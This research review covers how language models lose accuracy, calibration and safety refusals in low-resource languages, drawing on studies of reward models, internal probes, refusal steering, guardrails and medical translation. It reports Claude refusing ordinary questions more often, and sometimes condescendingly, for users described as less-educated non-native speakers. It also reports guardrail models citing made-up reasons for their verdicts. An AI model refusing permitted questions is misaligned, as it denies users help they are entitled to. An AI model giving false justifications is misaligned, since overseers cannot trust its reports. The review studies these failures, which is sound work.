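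They also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which doesn't support the figure. *M-RewardBench* tested about two dozen reward models in 23 languages, but none of these languages was among the five low-resource ones in the earlier study. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. The reward models did worse outside English, and the drop was larger on safety (about 6 points for the top ten) than on reasoning (about 2 points).

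Losses depended heavily on the type of reward model. General-purpose language models asked to judge answers lost an average of 3% compared with English, while models trained specifically to score or rank answers lost more than 8%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every non-English language. The accuracy of Tülu 2 13B, a smaller model, ranged from 73.6% in German to 57.5% in Persian, so some reward models come fairly close to guessing even in a language with far more text than Igbo.

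Some of the loss may be due to translation. Gureja and colleagues translated the pairs with Google Translate and had people check and filter them. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher with these translations than with those from a weaker system.

A reward model that is no better than chance also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning failed in the Llama 2 experiment. When Shen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model they had already tuned on safety examples, the harmful rate rose by 7.4 points in the low-resource languages and 8.6 points in the high-resource ones. The reward model was better than chance in the high-resource languages, so something else must have gone wrong in both groups.

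Reward models have improved since then. According to *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B outperform the models that Gureja and colleagues tested. But suitable data has remained scarce. *Relic* (2025), which adapts reward models to low-resource Indian languages using a few examples, notes that nearly all open reward models learned from rankings in high-resource languages. *mR3* (2025) describes research on multilingual reward models as very limited.

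The title of *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) suggests that automatic judges may also be too generous in low-resource languages. Such a judge could reward poor answers during training. Measuring its accuracy on pairs of answers in the same language wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge would inflate both scores equally.

It is therefore unknown whether reward models still perform no better than chance in Hausa or Igbo. One weak result from a Llama 2-era experiment is not enough to rule out reinforcement learning in these languages.

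### When safety training carries over

*All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety set of requests that Zhang and colleagues later used, had already found some evidence that English safety training has an effect in other languages, though not enough to make training in those languages unnecessary. Good safety in English also did not guarantee that the training would transfer well, since Vicuna was safer than Llama 2's chat version in English but less safe in the other languages.

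In a newer study of varieties of English, Lucas and colleagues tested 20 classifiers that label text as harmful or harmless. Average accuracy was 82.8% on standard American English and 67.1% on 50 other dialects. Classifiers trained on dialect examples reached 97.4% accuracy, and the gap shrank to at most 0.2 points. However, they still missed harmful text about 6 points more often in six dialects.

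Lucas and colleagues treat those remaining 6 points as evidence for a bottleneck in pre-training. But the overall gap nearly disappeared, which seems more telling and suggests that much of the original problem was a lack of dialect examples in later training. The comparison is limited, though, because a model trained on English can already read most of a sentence in another English dialect, while it may understand little of one in Igbo. It is also easier to teach a model to label harmful text than to refuse harmful requests while still helping with others.

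The two results are consistent if added safety examples work only when the model already reads the language fairly well. That would also fit the findings of Shah and colleagues, whose two most reliable models in the low-resource group had received training aimed at those languages. It would also be compatible with the large differences between developers in how well refusals carry over, since developers use different text and safety examples.

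Adding languages to post-training can also reduce performance if developers combine them carelessly. *CroCo* trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers in different languages, and varied the language of the request. Writing the request in the worse answer's language, rather than the better answer's, lowered performance in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. The model may have learned to avoid answering in the user's language.

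### Same question, different user

A model can also treat people differently when the language of the question stays the same. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions in English, each with a short biography of the supposed user. The biographies varied the user's education, country and command of English. All three models are now old, although Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who’s asking* presented the work as a new study in February 2026.

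On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. On 1,000 science questions, accuracy also fell for Claude and Llama, though the statistical evidence was weaker, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop. Accuracy fell most for users who were both non-native speakers and less educated.

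Only Claude's refusal rate clearly rose. It declined 3.6% of questions without a user biography and almost 11% when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker. GPT-4's rate fell from 0.19% to 0.03%, and Llama's fell from 1.95% to 1.83%. About 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language.

The questions were all in English, so a lack of training text in the user's language can't explain these changes. Claude answered many of the same questions correctly for other users, so it had the knowledge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that post-training may teach models to withhold answers from people they might mislead. They also suggest that human raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their own mistaken beliefs. According to Help Net Security, the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama fell more sharply for less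 educated users on questions designed to trigger misconceptions, which fits the second explanation.

The extra refusals are a different problem from the one in Amharic or Somali, because Claude became too cautious with ordinary questions, while small models in low-resource languages mostly fail to refuse harmful ones. Some of the biographies were caricatures, and few real users introduce themselves this way. Prejudice against non-native speakers in the pre-training text could have produced the same drop in accuracy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested no base models, so they couldn't separate the effect of this prejudice from that of post-training.

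## Do models hold the right information and fail to use it?

Models sometimes hold the right information and fail to use it. A model can form the right answer in its middle layers and then write a wrong one in the user's language, and some small models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally even when they fail to refuse. The best evidence concerns refusals, because researchers got three models to refuse many more harmful requests by adjusting a signal the models already had. Much of the evidence on accuracy and calibration comes from languages with plenty of text.

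### From one language to another inside a model

A language model passes text through a series of layers (32 in the 8-billion-weight Llama models). Each layer updates the activations, which are the numbers that represent each token, and the model converts the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. Activations in the first and last layers depend heavily on the language of the text, but in the middle layers the same question produces fairly similar activations in French and Russian.

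To answer a Swahili question, a model would then convert the Swahili into this shared representation, find the answer, and put the answer into Swahili. Finding the answer could work as well as it does in English while one of the other steps fails. If such failures cause the three declines, the right information should be readable in the middle layers when the output is wrong. Researchers should also be able to recover much of the loss without teaching the model anything new.

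The logit lens applies a model's final conversion step to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would have written if it had stopped there. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, used it on Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23-8B as they translated 400 individual words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. Among the correct words that appeared in the middle layers, 48.5% were English in Llama and 30.7% in Aya. The rest were mostly in other high-resource languages, so the shared representation isn't simply English.

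### Answers lost in the last layers

Bafna and colleagues counted a word as solved if any layer before the last produced the right word in any language except the source language. If *I* is the share of words solved in this sense and *F* is the share the model finally translated correctly, the share of failures that arose after the model had solved the word is about

$$\frac{I-F}{1-F}.$$

When 60% of the words were solved but only 20% were correct in the final output, the 40% lost in the last step made up half of all failures. The last step accounted for more than half of the failures in 78% of the language pairs for Llama and 65% for Aya, and its share was especially high when the target language was low-resource. Aya often failed to identify the meaning of Telugu source words, whatever the target language.

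The measure probably overstates failures in the last step. The middle layers have many chances to be right, in any of 35 languages, while the final answer has only one and must match a list of words from Google Translate. A correct Marathi synonym missing from that list would count as a failure.

Two studies of factual questions found that models sometimes form the correct answer in English but then give a wrong one in the target language. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), the correct English answer often ranked first in the middle-to-upper layers, and then a wrong answer in the target language overtook the right one in the final layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) also found cases like this, along with others in which the correct English answer never formed. In those cases, the model either lacked the fact or couldn't reach it from the question.

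Failures in the last step can't explain much of the accuracy loss on multiple-choice tests such as Global-MMLU, where the model only has to name an option letter. They matter more when a user wants a written reply.

Training experiments test more directly whether models have the knowledge. In *PolyFact*, Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) took 58,807 facts from the database Wikidata and turned each into a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. Before any further training, Qwen2.5 7B answered 54.2% of the questions correctly in nine high-resource languages and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. It answered correctly in all 12 languages for only 5.3% of the facts.

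They then trained the model by reinforcement learning. It answered each question separately in every language and earned a point for each right answer, plus a bonus point if all 12 answers were right. They compared this with CM-Align, an existing method that uses the model's English behaviour as the standard, and with ordinary training on the correct answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two columns come from KLAR, a separate test in which the model writes the answer itself.

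| Model and training | Multiple choice, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili | Written answers, languages in training | Written answers, ten other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, untrained | 37.5 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| OLMo 2, correct answers | 41.2 | 25.9 | 13.0 |
| OLMo 2, CM-Align | 38.6 | 36.4 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2, reinforcement learning | 38.9 | 33.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 42.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
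| Qwen2.5, correct answers | 48.1 | 50.5 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5, CM-Align | 44.1 | 53.3 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5, reinforcement learning | 45.7 | 57.1 | 44.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the share of correct answers Qwen2.5 wrote in languages absent from that training rose by 8.2 points. Von Rad and colleagues had removed test items that overlapped with the training facts, so the model can't have learned these answers during the training and must already have known many of them. Some of the gain may come from learning something simpler, such as how to give a short answer in the right language, but then too the model would have had the knowledge and failed to use it.

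The gains are modest, though, and don't extend to harder questions. Qwen2.5's accuracy on Global-MMLU fell by 2.1 points in the three lower-resource languages. Training on more text wasn't an easy alternative. When Qwen2.5 was trained on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text before any other step, its written-answer accuracy fell by 8.8 points in the training languages and 12.0 in the others. That is very little text compared with Qwen2.5's pre-training data, so the result is weak evidence of what far more text would do.

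### Confidence from earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues looked for a better measure of confidence in the middle layers. They let the model answer as usual and then asked how much probability each earlier layer would have given to that answer. The confidence at layer ℓ is

$$\mathrm{Conf}_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}_\ell)_{\hat y},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the layer's activations, *W* is the matrix that normally converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and $\hat y$ is the model's final answer. The answer stays the same, so this method can improve calibration but not accuracy.

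In English, calibration improved through to the last layer. In many other languages it was best a few layers earlier, from layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, and then got worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that English-centred training has fitted the last layer to English. The models with the most English-centred post-training had the largest gaps, which supports this only indirectly.

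Their method, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), chooses layers separately for each language. For Swahili, for example, it uses a set of Swahili questions with known answers to find every layer whose ECE is lower than the last layer's, then averages the probabilities from those layers. The table compares LACE with simpler choices of layers on exam questions in 15 languages. All figures are percentages.

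| Source of the confidence | Llama 3, ECE | Llama 3, AUROC | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 64.1 | 24.4 | 68.3 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3 | 71.4 | 17.6 | 66.7 |
| Average of better layers, same for all languages | 11.8 | 73.9 | 13.1 | 68.6 |
| LACE | 6.0 | 72.9 | 11.4 | 68.4 |
| LACE with temperature scaling | 4.3 | 73.4 | 4.9 | 68.5 |

The AUROC columns matter more here than the fall in ECE. An earlier layer can have a low ECE just because it assigns lower confidence to every answer. On 100 Bengali mathematics problems, of which Llama 3 solved 18, one measure's ECE fell from 66.0% at the last layer to 1.6% at layer 23. A layer that gave every answer 18% confidence would have an ECE at least as low, even though it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ECEs on the exam questions may also have the binning problem that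 affected these researchers' other figures.

With LACE, Llama 3's AUROC rose by about 9 points. Lowering confidence uniformly could not have done that, so its earlier layers do separate right answers from wrong ones better than its last layer. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, AUROC rose from 65.2% to 79.4%. In Aya it hardly changed, so LACE only brought Aya's confidence closer to its accuracy. Whether a model holds information about its own errors that its output doesn't reflect seems to depend on the model.

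The benefit was smaller when Llama 3 had to write its answers. LACE cut the average ECE in languages other than English from 38.4% to 19.3% on mathematics problems, but only from 25.7% to 21.1% on factual questions. In English, LACE made calibration worse by about 3 points on both.

### Can a probe trained in one language predict errors in another?

If the signal about correctness is shared between languages, a probe trained in one language should work in others. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on French questions and tested it on English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The probe estimates the probability that an answer is right from a learned weighted average of the activations from all layers. Removing the middle layers reduced its performance most.

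For Qwen3 8B on open-ended factual questions, a probe trained on French had an AUROC of 82% in French, 82% in Spanish, 80% in Russian and 64% in Japanese. A probe trained on Japanese reached 87% in Japanese, so the information was available but the French probe failed to detect most of it. All six languages have ample text, each accounting for more than 1% of web pages. Kyriakou and colleagues expect weaker results in less-resourced languages.

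The probe also found little information that wasn't already in the output. The probability of the answer's tokens ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 81% in Spanish, 79% in Russian and 81% in Japanese. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 16% to 20% in these three languages, compared with 56% to 62% for the token probabilities.

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, for capitals, countries and official languages in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They also asked exam questions in every language except Urdu. They then trained small classifiers on the models' activations to detect wrong answers.

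When a classifier was trained and tested in the same language, its AUROC fell much less than the model's accuracy. On questions about capitals, accuracy was on average 64% lower in Bengali than in English, while the classifier's AUROC was only 6% lower. On science and mathematics exam questions, the drops were closer, at 31% for accuracy and 18% for AUROC.

A classifier trained only on English barely beat chance in the other scripts. Its AUROC on capitals was about 80% in English but roughly 52% to 56% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training on all five languages together raised those scores to around 70%. The English-only result seems to count against a signal shared across languages, though Datta and colleagues read activations from the last layer, where languages differ most. Nobody seems to have tried the French probe's approach, which emphasizes the middle layers, in Bengali or Urdu.

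The same-language result could also arise if a classifier trained on thousands of Bengali questions learned which questions the model tends to get wrong, such as those about small American counties, without detecting anything about the model's own certainty. Xia and colleagues' simulation showed how well question difficulty alone can predict errors.

One study, *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026), did include Amharic. It tested a detector that reads activations from many layers, using translated pairs of questions and ready-made answers labelled right or wrong. This tests whether the activations reflect the truth of a statement, but it doesn't test whether a model can detect errors in its own Amharic answers.

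### Harmfulness that doesn't lead to refusal

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues found that their three models refused half as many harmful requests in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, and tried to determine which was happening.

The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This gave them a direction in activation space, and they used a request's position along it as its harmfulness score. They then scored requests in the low-resource languages, which they had not used to find the direction. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were well above chance.

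But harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages than in English. Suppose that in English harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, and that the model tends to refuse above 5. If the scores in Khmer are 4 and 0, they still separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, but no harmful request reaches 5. A lower threshold for Khmer would fix this.

In rough outline, their repair uses a small classifier, trained mostly on high-resource activations, to label each request as harmful or harmless. In the target language, 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples help to set the classifier's threshold. The method strengthens the harmfulness signal inside the model for requests labelled harmful, which makes refusal more likely, and weakens it for requests labelled harmless. It doesn't change the model's weights.

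On average across the six low-resource languages, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. The first three columns of numbers give the difference between these two rates, in percentage points. The last column shows how many of the harmful requests that were still not refused had been correctly labelled harmful.

| Model | Before | Repair without target-language examples | Repair with 32 of each kind | Remaining failures labelled harmful (%) |
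|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 67.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 50.3 |

Qwen and Gemma improved a lot without examples in the target languages, which suggests they already had usable information about harm in those languages. Llama got worse until the threshold was reset. Accuracy on Global-MMLU hardly changed for any of the three models.

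The repair raised Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests in Amharic from 4.4% to 32.2%, still far below its 89.5% in English. In two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had flagged the request as harmful, but the strengthened signal still didn't produce a refusal. Garbled replies may account for some of these. Almost all of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the classifier hadn't flagged.

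A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies harm, such as the mention of a weapon. Gemma's classifier passed one check for this by correctly labelling about 90% of requests in two other collections, including the one written for Indonesia. It needed at most one example from the new collection to set its threshold. Llama's classifier was less accurate, at 76.5% and 71.3%.

### Why another study found almost no signal

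Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. They built LoDNA, a set of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with a corrected literal translation and a version that native speakers adapted to local culture. They also subtracted average activations to get a direction, but from English requests alone. They then measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests remained in each language:

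$$\text{signal retained}=\frac{\mathbf r_{\text{en}}\cdot\mathbf r_{\ell}}{\mathbf r_{\text{en}}\cdot\mathbf r_{\text{en}}}\times 100\%,$$

where $\mathbf r_{\text{en}}$ is the average activation for harmful English requests minus that for harmless ones, and $\mathbf r_{\ell}$ is the same difference in language ℓ. The table gives the results for literal translations at layer 16, in per cent.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
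|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

Less than 10% of the English signal remained in every case except Swahili in Llama. The culturally adapted requests gave similar figures.

Aziz and colleagues measured how often harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, while Oppong and colleagues measured how much higher. A small difference can still separate the groups perfectly if the scores within each group are close together, but not if they are as spread out as in English. Suppose that harmful English requests outscore harmless ones 98% of the time and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. If the difference shrank to 10% of its English size and the spread stayed the same, harmful requests would outscore harmless ones about 58% of the time, far below what Aziz and colleagues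 usually found.

The size of the signal also cannot explain the negative numbers. In six of the 12 combinations, harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones on average. In three of those six (Amharic in Llama and Qwen, and Swahili in Qwen), Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests still tended to score higher, despite the lower average.

Other differences between the studies probably matter too. A direction averaged over ten languages should be less specific to English than one taken from English alone. Aziz and colleagues also chose a layer for each model (layer 10 in Llama, for example) and used different requests. Results varied with the method even within the LoDNA study. In Mistral, a separate English-trained probe often labelled Swahili requests unsafe, although the retained signal was negative. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that splitting Amharic words into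 many fragments may also have distorted the activations.

Oppong and colleagues also conclude that the models understand the harmful ideas but don't connect them to refusal. Their evidence is that the literal and adapted versions of the requests match closely inside the models. But two versions of the same request in Hausa would probably match whether or not a model had recognized any harm. Better evidence is a reply in which Mistral evidently understood a harmful request, because it complied in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

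Calculating both measures on the same activations could settle much of the disagreement. For now, the repair is the stronger evidence because it changed what the models did, whereas the LoDNA results are correlations. But the repair was tested on only three small models, and not in Twi or Hausa.

### Does working in English help?

If a model has an ability in English that it can't apply in Yoruba, translating the question into English should let the model use it. Translation nearly doubled Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the reading questions in Urdu and Yoruba. The passage contained the answer, so the model's trouble was in reading the languages. Failure to use an ability is therefore hard to distinguish here from a shortage of training text, because the model can do the task but has learned too little Yoruba to recognise it.

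Mitra and Agrawal found that translation did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which answered about 44% of the same reading questions correctly with or without it. This result is odd because Llama scored 81.8% on the English versions for a group of high-resource languages but 44.3% on those for Urdu and Yoruba. The items are parallel, so the English versions should be the same for both groups. Something other than language must have lowered the second score, perhaps the blank or invalid answers that appear in the paper's printed examples.

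The same check casts doubt on the finding that translation worsens calibration on harder exam questions. Qwen's ECE on the English versions was 18.2% for the Urdu and Yoruba group and 13.0% for the high-resource group, although the English questions should again be the same for both. So a gap about as large as the rise in ECE after translation can appear without any difference in language.

Giving Qwen each question in both languages raised accuracy further, from 35.9% with English alone to 44.6%. The high-resource group gained just as much, so the benefit may come partly from seeing the question twice. ECE was 1 to 8 points higher with bilingual prompts than with the original language in all three resource groups, so better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. However, reasoning in English did improve uncertainty estimates in tests by Alfarano and colleagues.

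Which part of the prompt is in English also matters. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), English system prompts gave slightly lower accuracy and consistency than those in the language of the question. *Blessing of Multilinguality* compared different languages for the solved examples placed before a question. For questions in low-resource languages, examples in the same language or in a mixture of languages worked significantly better than English ones.

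Translation can also remove information needed to answer a question. *CulturALL* (2026) tested questions grounded in local culture in 14 languages. When the questions were translated into English, accuracy was 36.4%, about 8% lower than with the original wording. Asking in English might therefore get a Yoruba speaker a better answer about chemistry but a worse one about a local custom.

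## What should be checked before a model is deployed in a low-resource language?

Before deploying a model in a low-resource language, a company should test three things in that language: how often the model answers correctly, whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and which harmful and harmless requests it refuses. English results can't replace any of these tests. A confidence threshold that lets through 5% errors in English lets through 10% in Tamil, and some automatic safety filters classify the same answer differently when their instructions are in another language. A few hundred answers checked by speakers of the language are enough to reset a threshold, but too few to rule out rare, dangerous errors.

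### Why a joint decline is worse

If a model makes more mistakes in Yoruba but has low confidence in those answers, software can send them to a person for review. Uninformative confidence matters less when the model is nearly always right, because there are few mistakes to catch. When accuracy falls and confidence also becomes less informative, the model makes more mistakes and a larger share of them go undetected.

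Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong in English and a confidence check catches half of these errors, so users see errors on 5% of questions. In Yoruba, the model gets 20% wrong and the check catches only a quarter of the errors, so users see errors on 15% of questions. Users therefore see three times as many errors in Yoruba as in English, although the model makes only twice as many.

Harmful requests present the same problem. A company that expects its model to miss some of them may add a second model as a filter. If the filter also performs poorly in Yoruba, it will tend to miss the same requests.

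### An English threshold in Tamil

Du and colleagues tested how well a threshold set in English works in other languages. For each of their 25 decision models, they found the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers were 95% accurate in English, then applied it to 13 other languages. Average accuracy fell below 95% in all 13, from 93.8% in Malay to 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil.

The table converts their averages into results for 1,000 questions.

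| | English | Tamil, English threshold | Tamil, threshold reset to 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 850 | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 43 | 80 | 30 |
| Answers sent to a person | 150 | 200 | 400 |

The English threshold sends slightly more Tamil answers than English ones to a person, but not nearly enough. Resetting it for Tamil raises the number from 200 to 400. Only about 50 of the extra 200 answers are wrong, so people check about four answers for each additional error they catch. The workload is high partly because the models make more errors in Tamil, and partly because their confidence scores are less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

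Resetting the threshold also requires questions with known answers in the language. Averaged over the languages, accepted answers to new questions were 93.7% accurate when the threshold was set with 50 such questions, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500, so most of the benefit comes from the first 200. These are averages, however, and a company checking one model in one language with 200 accepted answers can measure an accuracy near 95% only to within about 3 percentage points either way. That is usually enough to notice a fall to 90% but not to 93%.

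A company can also use the same questions to rescale the model's probabilities. Doing this with 500 questions per language lowered the pooled calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%.

### Passing hard questions to a larger model

Some companies save money by letting a small model answer first and passing the questions it is less confident about to a larger one. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of models. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion weights and the larger ones 3 to 4 billion. The paper measured confidence as the difference in probability between the small model's first and second choices.

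Low confidence is useful only if it picks out the errors that the larger model would correct. It did this moderately well when the task was to identify a text's topic (average AUROC 70.5%), less well on reading questions (61.2%), and about as well as chance on knowledge and reasoning questions (51.0%). On the knowledge and reasoning questions, the small models got between 63% and 86% wrong even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence.

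The larger models could have corrected many of these errors. When half of the knowledge and reasoning questions were passed to them, choosing those questions by confidence gave an accuracy of 20% to 25%, while a perfect choice would have given 33% to 36%.

Using a single confidence ranking for all four languages also meant that the share of questions passed to the larger model differed between languages, by as much as 30 percentage points. English questions were passed on least often, on average 44% of the time compared with 53% for Bengali, probably because the small models were more confident in English. When Hossen and colleagues gave each language an equal quota, average accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.5% in English and fell from 49.1% to 48.5% in Bengali. The single ranking therefore did not harm the languages with less text the most.

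A company shouldn't assume that routing some questions to a larger model catches errors just because it saves money. When a quarter of the questions went to the larger model, running time was 28% to 58% lower than when it handled all of them, but on knowledge questions the choice of which ones to pass on was close to arbitrary. This evidence is limited, since none of the four languages is far below the low-resource cut-off and larger models may have more useful confidence.

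### Can users catch the errors?

Chatbot users usually see confidence expressed in wording such as "I think it's" or "It's definitely", rather than as a probability. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how people respond to such wording. They asked GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all released in 2024, to answer exam questions and express how sure they were. They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese.

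Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Under each question, they saw only the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Because the same people took part in both languages, differences between the languages are unlikely to come from differences between participants.

The table shows how often participants relied on strongly worded answers and how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. Multiplying the two gives the chance that such an answer is wrong and the user relies on it. All figures are percentages.

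| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants relied on strong wording | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Wrong and relied on | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |

The last row covers only strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's answers in English and 53% in German. In Japanese the share was at most 41%, because GPT-4o hedged 59% of the time. As a share of all answers, the risk would be about 3.1% in English, 5.1% in German and no more than 4.8% in Japanese, so the disadvantage for Japanese users is smaller than the table suggests. But participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging protected them less than it would have protected English speakers.

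The smaller Llama model appeared to do much worse, getting 77% of its strongly worded German answers wrong. But its overall accuracy in German was only 23%, slightly below chance, so a problem with the prompts or the answer format may explain much of the 77% error rate.

Rathi and colleagues tested only high-resource languages, so their experiment doesn't show how Amharic or Khmer speakers would respond. Their result is still a good reason not to count on users as the main safeguard. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), also notes that users often treat confident wording as a sign that an answer is reliable. Removing the confident phrases wouldn't solve the problem, because people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. The participants could also choose to look the answer up, which is harder for someone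 who reads only Tigrinya and finds little about the subject online.

### Mistranslated medical instructions

The most widely repeated examples of harm in a low-resource language come from medicine. In Tigrinya, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. Digital Trends took these examples from Rina Chandran's article in the news outlet Rest of World, and the blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes all over again* quotes the same article.

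The original source is probably *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), which tested a publicly available translation system on medical sentences in Amharic and Tigrinya. If the examples are from this paper, they are test results for a translation program, not advice that a chatbot gave to patients. Errors were most common in sentences with medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms or figurative language. Neither rewording the sentences first nor translating them through a related language reduced the clinical risk when the underlying system was poor.

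Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, found that both ChatGPT and Google Translate produced nonsense and invented words when translating hospital discharge instructions into Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. She advises against using either without a certified translator.

Results for larger languages are much better. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate to translate emergency department instructions into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. At least 90% of the Spanish and Chinese sentences were accurate, and at most 6% of translations could have caused clinical harm. Even so, if each sentence has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, ten sentences have only a 35% chance of all being right. A hospital that tests single sentences should therefore also have someone check whole documents.

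Translation into English can go wrong too, which matters for systems that translate a question before answering it. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives examples from Google's Gemini. In a medical conversation in Dinka, a language of South Sudan, Gemini translated a phrase about a history of diabetes as a question about a name given "in the sugar". In Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, it translated a sentence about medical equipment into readable English with the opposite meaning. A fluent error like this is particularly hard to catch. The model that answers the English question may be justifiably confident in its answer, because the mistake is in the question it received.

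### Filters that change their verdict with the language

Many companies add a guardrail, a separate program that checks a model's answers against a written policy. Guardrails are often language models themselves, so they can have the same weaknesses. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested three guardrails using 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask. They put each question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small in both English and Farsi. Each guardrail then judged every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

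A guardrail should judge an answer the same way whatever language its policy is written in. When the policy's language changed, Glider, which rates answers on a five-point scale, changed its rating by at least two points in 43% of cases. A guardrail built on GPT-5-nano, which only passes or fails an answer, changed its verdict in 15%.

FlowJudge, which also used a five-point scale, changed its rating by two points or more in only 2% of cases. But it gave nearly everything a high rating, so this consistency is weak evidence that its ratings are accurate. A Farsi-speaking researcher rated Mistral Small's answers 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi, whereas FlowJudge rated the Farsi answers higher, with averages of 4.53 in English and 4.74 in Farsi.

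The guardrails' explanations also included made-up reasons, more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. Glider's criticism of one answer cited terms that didn't appear in it. FlowJudge labelled another dangerous for discouraging medical care, which the answer hadn't done. A company that reads the explanations without checking them against the answers could easily believe that the guardrail works.

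The test was small. One of the two researchers supplied all the human ratings, and two of the guardrails ran only once, so some of the changes may be random. Guardrails may do worse in Tigrinya or Dinka, which have far less text online than Farsi. A general safety policy isn't enough in any language, as the asylum questions show. Telling someone to contact their country's embassy sounds harmless, but it could endanger a person who is fleeing that country's government.

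Human reviewers are a dependable backup only if they know the language. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation covers fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who reviewed TikTok videos in Kenya. Many were in languages he didn't understand, such as Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had. TikTok told the Christian Science Monitor that it was expanding its language coverage, but declined to name the African languages its automatic tools cover.

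### What laboratories and governments test

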